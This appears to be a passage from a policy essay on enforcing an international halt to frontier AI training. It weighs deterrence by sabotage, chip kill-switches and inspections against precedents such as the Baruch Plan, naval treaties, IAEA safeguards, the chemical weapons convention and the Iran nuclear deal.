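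Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The comparison with the grid is only partly convincing, because automated research happens inside a company's computers and would be harder to notice than a national blackout.

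A treaty could provide a much clearer trigger for action. *Refining MAIM* recommends acting earlier, when a country concentrates large numbers of chips or builds the factories to make them. Other governments can observe both more easily than they can measure a model's abilities.

Even with a clear trigger, spies could make mistakes. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which American officials might mistake for a superintelligence project. They could also miss a real project. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals.

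Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that American spies would detect a real project 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. About two thirds of alarms would then be false. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how even fairly good intelligence could lead a government to attack the wrong target.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, and that MAIM at least encourages governments to let inspectors in. *Refining MAIM* calls that argument circular because a country needs inspections to know when to attack, but has to threaten an attack to get the inspections. The country could instead threaten something else, such as the rival's trade or power grid, but that would be closer to blackmail and more likely to start a wider conflict.

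Another objection is that a large country has too many targets. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are much more vulnerable, because they depend on a few huge, hot data centres and a fragile supply of chips. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, building underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that expected to dominate the world as a result might still accept the delay and expense.

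Mazarr worries most that each country would constantly watch for signs that the other was about to win or attack. He and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Under MAIM, unlike under nuclear deterrence, a country gains by attacking first, before its rival finishes its AI project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't depend on retaliation, and that escalating through small attacks gives the other country chances to back down. They also see sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, but the country under attack may see its own project as self-defence against such a bid.

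Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, and that data centres be hidden, dispersed and fortified so that an attack would achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These measures would reduce the temptation to strike first, but they would also make a halt much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find and monitor the hidden sites.

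### A small country outside the agreement

A hypothetical country has no nuclear weapons, never joined the agreement, and has one campus with 100,000 imported H100s. It begins a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The United States and China both want it to stop.

Members of the agreement have several months to try milder responses against a state that breaks the rules. They can cut off spare parts, block the state's trade and offer it access to permitted AI if it gives up the project. If an American company owns the chips, the US government can order the company to switch them off. Hackers can also slow the training run. If none of this works, one airstrike could destroy the project, and the state couldn't replace the chips because members control the factories. A government that expects this will probably give in before anyone attacks.

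Force could work even if the country had dispersed its chips. Suppose it spread them over 20 sites and the attackers found only 15. The remaining 25,000 chips would need more than three years to finish the run, which would leave time to look for the other five sites.

Such an attack could still kill technicians, cut off the site's ordinary customers and persuade other countries to hide their own data centres. It would be much riskier if the country had a nuclear-armed protector, or if the attackers weren't sure what the site was doing. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on the evidence, because if either shielded the country, an attack could turn into a confrontation between the two.

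### China

China has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so an attack that would cripple a small country would only delay it. If the United States destroyed 90% of them, the remaining 150,000 could still complete 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about six months if China could connect them. To extend that to ten years, the United States would have to destroy about 99.5% of the original stock. It would have to find nearly all of China's data centres, including any hidden ones, and strike them before China could respond with nuclear weapons.

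Under MIRI's draft agreement, members promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation and not to retaliate. But a Chinese government under attack for breaking the agreement would be unlikely to keep that promise.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers the reverse case, in which China tries to stop an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the project by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and that an attack on AI infrastructure could seem more aggressive than the attacker intended, because so much of a country's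 economy and military depends on that infrastructure.

The figures are personal judgements and don't transfer exactly to an American attempt to stop China. But they suggest that even someone who finds the logic of MAIM fairly strong shouldn't rely on it. Cyber sabotage is probably the most the United States could use against China without a high risk of war, and it would gain weeks or months.

An agreement with China therefore has to work mainly without attacks. Scher and colleagues mention two technical options that their draft leaves out. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. Or new chips could require regular approval from several countries and stop working when that approval expired.

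If chips stop working when their approval expires, nobody has to decide to attack, which is an advantage. With 30-day approvals, a violator with 100,000 H100s could complete at most about a tenth of a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before its chips stopped. But if China could use all 1.5 million H100-equivalents together, it would finish the run in 19 days, so approvals for large countries would have to expire within a few days.

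Both options would depend on hardware that a determined government couldn't modify, and approval would cover only new chips. They would also let the American and Chinese governments shut down computers that each other's hospitals and banks rely on. Each government would worry that the other might use this power in an unrelated dispute, or that hackers might gain control of it.

China's own view of the danger would matter more than any penalty. In the earlier example, a government that put the chance of losing control at 20% needed no threat to keep to a joint halt, as long as it trusted its rival to comply. A government that put the chance at 5% gained 5 points by cheating, and no other country has a safe way to impose a penalty that large on a nuclear power.

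## How states have given up strategic facilities before

No outside power can safely force China or the United States to close its data centres, so both would have to agree. Governments have sometimes agreed to give up weapons or factories they considered important. Rival navies scrapped battleships in the 1920s, and more than a dozen countries shut down chemical weapons plants after 1997. Other governments signed agreements and then cheated. The most ambitious plan, to put atomic energy under a single international owner, never took effect.

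### International ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer grew out of a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed that March, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer leading its consultants. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the committee thought that inspections alone could not stop governments from misusing their own atomic plants. It wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and every plant with a military use. Governments could keep power stations and civilian research, using fuel that the authority supplied in a form supposedly useless for bombs. (No such form exists, though experts then believed it did.)

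This authority is the closest precedent for Hogarth's island, but it would have spread its plants over many countries. If the system had collapsed and each government had seized the plants on its soil, none would have had a large advantage. A consortium with a single site in Singapore would lack that protection, because whoever seized the site would have the world's only frontier project.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, turned the report into official American policy and presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also insisted that the Soviet Union begin by letting outsiders survey its resources, while the United States went on making bombs. Under the American terms, which Australia's external affairs minister quoted in a cable home, "manufacture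 of atomic bombs shall stop" only after the controls were working and punishments were in place (Evatt, in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*).

Washington could therefore have learned Soviet secrets and withdrawn before giving up much itself. The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both first. China's equivalent cards would be the number of its chips and how far behind its laboratories are.

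Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of the treaty's taking effect, governments would punish their own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm at once in return for a promise. In November the Soviet foreign minister added permanent international inspections to the offer, but neither side accepted the other's order. The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* says Baruch's plan had no chance of adoption by early 1947, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

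A better timetable probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have continued it whatever happened at the talks, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Many American officials were lukewarm about the plan too, because they expected their monopoly to last for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and uranium to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

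An AI agreement would face the same dispute over who goes first. MIRI's draft handles it better than the Baruch Plan did, because both countries would have the same 120 days to declare their clusters. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the atomic talks also faced a deeper problem, since any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival. Inspectors can now check some things without seeing the secrets behind them, for example by using a hash of a trained model, but they would still have to know where a country's data centres are.

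Baruch's fight over the veto was probably a mistake. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the agreement, the other countries would be free to act whatever the Security Council decided. Under MIRI's draft, other countries would likewise be free to respond to a violation even if the United States or China vetoed penalties. The American and Chinese vetoes over inspections matter much more, because they could stop other countries from finding out about a violation.

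The atomic bomb project also suggests that AI research would be hard to keep secret, even on an island. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got into the American bomb project despite its heavy security. He concludes that the key ideas of an equally well-guarded AI project would leak at a similar rate and that rivals would stay close behind.

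### Scrapping battleships

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to prevent an arms race after the First World War. It set American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 and gave France and Italy about a third of the American tonnage each. The treaty named the ships to be scrapped, much as an AI agreement might list chips by serial number. An encyclopedia article on the *Washington Naval Treaty* counts 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese ships to be scrapped, though the American total includes some that were only planned.

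All the signatories saved money. Japan also avoided a building race it would have lost, because American industry was far larger. The treaty provided for no inspectors and hardly needed any for battleships, because they took years to build, foreign naval officers could watch the shipyards, and a battleship was useful only once it put to sea. A data centre with 100,000 chips is also hard to build unnoticed, but its chips can be used without ever leaving the building.

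The treaty limited battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers. The US Navy's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that it did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the navies soon began competing to build cruisers. Another treaty closed much of that gap in 1930. A cap on large training runs could similarly push developers towards improving finished models or finding methods that need less compute. Smaller violations were harder to detect. Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than the permitted 10,000 tons and reported lower figures.

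Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. It then built the two largest battleships in history behind screens that hid their size. This partly supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that China won't accept permanent second place. But Japan accepted second place for more than a decade, while its leaders thought a race would leave them worse off. An AI agreement that lasted as long would gain far more time than the months expected from a halt by the United States alone, though its negotiators should plan for the weaker party to demand equality later.

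### Inspecting declared nuclear sites

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, and nearly all the others eventually promised never to acquire any. In return they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours weren't building bombs.

The nuclear powers also made the treaty easier to accept by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection, which eased fears that inspections would put other countries' industries at a disadvantage (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Hatz also cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the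 major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

Each country declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors weigh it, take samples and install cameras. They usually return monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on the material. The agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the theft of enough material for one weapon, which it defines as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Baker found no known attempt to take that much from an inspected site in about 50 years.

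Governments that wanted a bomb, including those of Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, built secret sites while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones. Iraq hid part of its programme in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and other countries learned how close it had come to making a weapon only after they defeated it in the 1991 Gulf War. The negotiators of the inspection rules had assumed that most countries couldn't build a secret plant and that spies would find any that was built. They also believed that no government would let inspectors look wherever they liked.

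After Iraq, the IAEA wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit and take samples at almost any location, with some restrictions. At declared sites they may give as little as two hours' notice. Baker knows of no country that built a secret plant to produce nuclear fuel while the protocol was in force there. That is encouraging, but few have tried, and each country has to accept the protocol separately. The agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services. In 2021 it had not yet ruled out secret nuclear work in 60 of the 132 countries with both the protocol and the earlier agreement.

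Iraq's nuclear programme supports Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that enforcement would fail first in the search for hidden sites. An AI agreement should therefore give its inspectors, from the start, the powers that nuclear inspectors received only after a near disaster.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived those four failures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compares one superintelligence built by anyone outside its agreement to a mass nuclear exchange. If that comparison is right, an AI halt would have to work much better than the most successful nuclear treaty.

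South Africa is the clearest example of a country that gave up nuclear weapons it had built itself. It dismantled its six bombs around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and its white minority government was preparing to give up power. It no longer had a reason to keep them, so nobody needed to force it. Its cooperation also helped the IAEA learn how to check that a country has no hidden programme.

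The United States and the Soviet Union, two hostile nuclear powers, also came to let each other's inspectors into their most sensitive sites, though this took 15 years. The Soviets refused inspections in 1972 for fear of spies, so the two countries' first arms treaties relied on satellites. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles allowed inspectors onto missile bases, and a 1991 treaty extended inspections to long-range missiles. Under a later agreement, soldiers put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the treaties with thorough inspections. Twenty-six years after the 1987 treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile.

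### Chemical plants and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is the best example of countries destroying working factories. Its members had to declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both under international inspection. They could convert some plants to peaceful production if the inspectors agreed. Governments declared 97 plants and about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stock in 2023.

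Ordinary chemical companies could keep operating, but many had to report what they made and accept inspections. An AI agreement that allowed existing models but banned new frontier ones would need a similar system. Inspecting chips would be harder, however, because a chip holds no lasting trace of the model it helped to train, whereas chemical inspectors can identify a nerve agent from a sample.

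The convention also has a much stronger rule for suspected sites than MIRI's draft. Any member can request a challenge inspection. The accused country cannot veto it, and the organisation's council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. But no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear that a request would force them to reveal their spies, or that inspectors would find nothing and clear a guilty country.

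Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention kept or rebuilt part of what they had promised to destroy. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A UN-backed inquiry later found that its forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Also in 2017, inspectors announced that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. A few months later someone tried to kill a former Russian spy in England with another nerve agent, Novichok, and the British government blamed Moscow. Both governments gave up most of what they had declared and apparently kept a small amount for special uses. Keeping a small amount would be much more dangerous with AI if a single hidden cluster could train a forbidden model.

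Biological weapons are an even worse precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned these weapons entirely but did not provide for inspectors. The United States had already given up its programme. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, secretly expanded its programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

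This makes whistleblowers look less reliable than in the earlier calculation, which gave a secret team of 300 a 95% chance of exposure each year. Suppose the Soviet programme had 20,000 staff for 15 years before one person revealed its scale. That is one disclosure in 300,000 person-years, and at that rate a team of 300 would have only a 0.1% chance of exposure each year. One case can't give a reliable rate, and Soviet scientists could rarely travel abroad. But a closed state can evidently keep a very large programme secret for a long time.

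### Iran's centrifuges

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its production of enriched uranium. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It agreed to use only 5,060 of them for enrichment, and it sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. American officials estimated that the agreement would lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. The agreement is the closest precedent for a treaty that lengthens breakout time without closing an industry.

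Iran agreed because sanctions had badly damaged its economy and the other countries offered to lift them. Sanctions can therefore work, though Iran did not agree until nine years after the UN first imposed them.

The IAEA monitored the whole supply chain, including uranium mines and mills, centrifuge workshops and stores of surplus centrifuges. Iran also needed approval through a UN channel to import nuclear equipment, which Baker considers the only new kind of monitoring in the deal. Inspectors later found uranium particles at three undeclared sites, and Iran struggled to explain them. Baker adds that nobody knows how much time passed between the work at those sites and its discovery.

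Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year and ended the extra inspections in 2021. It also installed faster centrifuges. In February 2023 an American defence official said Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

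Under the deal, Iran stored most of its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them, and MIRI's draft would likewise keep AI chips intact. Iran also kept its engineers and research, so it ended up with better machines than it had before the deal. If governments halted AI training but research continued, a country that left the agreement could resume training with better methods.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Iran has not since let inspectors back into the bombed sites or accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to the purity needed for weapons (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

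Another enrichment plant may have survived. Iran declared a new one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November in which the IAEA says it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

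Another war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit Iranian nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, insisted that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)). Murphy reports that by November, the only site the agency had inspected in Iran in the previous quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power station.

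The strikes destroyed equipment whose location was known, but they also ended the inspections that might have located the rest. An air strike on a declared data centre could have the same result if the government had already moved some of the chips. Hidden chips would be a shorter-lived problem for the attackers than hidden enriched uranium, because chips wear out or fall behind within a few years while the uranium stays usable indefinitely.

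### How AI chips compare

Baker studied these nuclear agreements to see whether governments could verify limits on AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He thinks they could, with enough preparation. Engineers would need to develop secure and affordable checks that don't expose the owner's secrets, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could strengthen it later. With both in place, he thinks the main problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have already managed.

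The table compares chips with nuclear material on the points that matter most for enforcement.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | What this does to enforcement of an AI halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Uranium comes from many countries | Very few firms make the best chips | Makes it easier |
| Traces | Particles that inspectors can collect nearby | Heat and electricity use | Makes it harder |
| Amount needed | Roughly constant | Falls about threefold a year | Makes it harder |
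| Civilian use | Mainly power, medicine and research | Much of the economy | Makes it harder |
| Useful life | Centuries or longer | A few years | Makes hidden stocks less lasting |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Mostly forecasts and smaller incidents | Makes it harder |

The most important difference is probably that the amount of AI compute needed for a given capability falls every year. If uranium behaved the same way, a bomb that took 25 kilograms this year would take about 8 next year and 100 grams in five years. Inspectors could not have kept up, however precisely they measured. Baker suggests raising the technical standard as inspectors gain experience, because every strong nuclear inspection system followed a weaker one. But the Additional Protocol came 27 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and an AI agreement would have to improve far more quickly.

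Cost is less of a problem. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost roughly the same or less if the rules covered only large-scale work in data centres. There are far more chips now than when he wrote, but even ten times the IAEA's spending would be less than 0.2% of the almost $1 trillion that companies and governments are spending on data centres in 2026.

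Many researchers think the nuclear comparison is misleading. Hatz lists their main objections. AI is a general technology used throughout society, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do most of the work. Experts also disagree about how dangerous it is, and it changes fast and unpredictably. These objections are strong against simply copying the IAEA but weaker against a limit on very large training runs, at least while those runs need thousands of chips.

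Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Governments also sometimes consider ideas that would normally seem absurd, such as the American offer in 1946 to hand its bombs to the United Nations. A terrible war and the destruction of two cities made that possible, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that AI may give no such visible warning before governments have to decide. They also see one advantage in the case of AI, because today's great powers know more about each other and have less to gain from each other's losses than the Americans and Soviets did.

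A harder objection is that most of these countries gave up weapons they had little use for. Chemical weapons do little against a prepared army, and their main owners still had nuclear weapons. South Africa no longer wanted its bombs. The superpowers could limit their warheads because a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from a few thousand more, and the 1991 treaty still allowed each side 6,000. Iran did give up something it valued, but only after years of sanctions, and it kept the means to rebuild. AI's economic value is still growing, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops adding to a country's power.

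So none of these cases shows a great power giving up a technology that was becoming more valuable. The closest attempt was the American offer of 1946, which came with conditions the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse.
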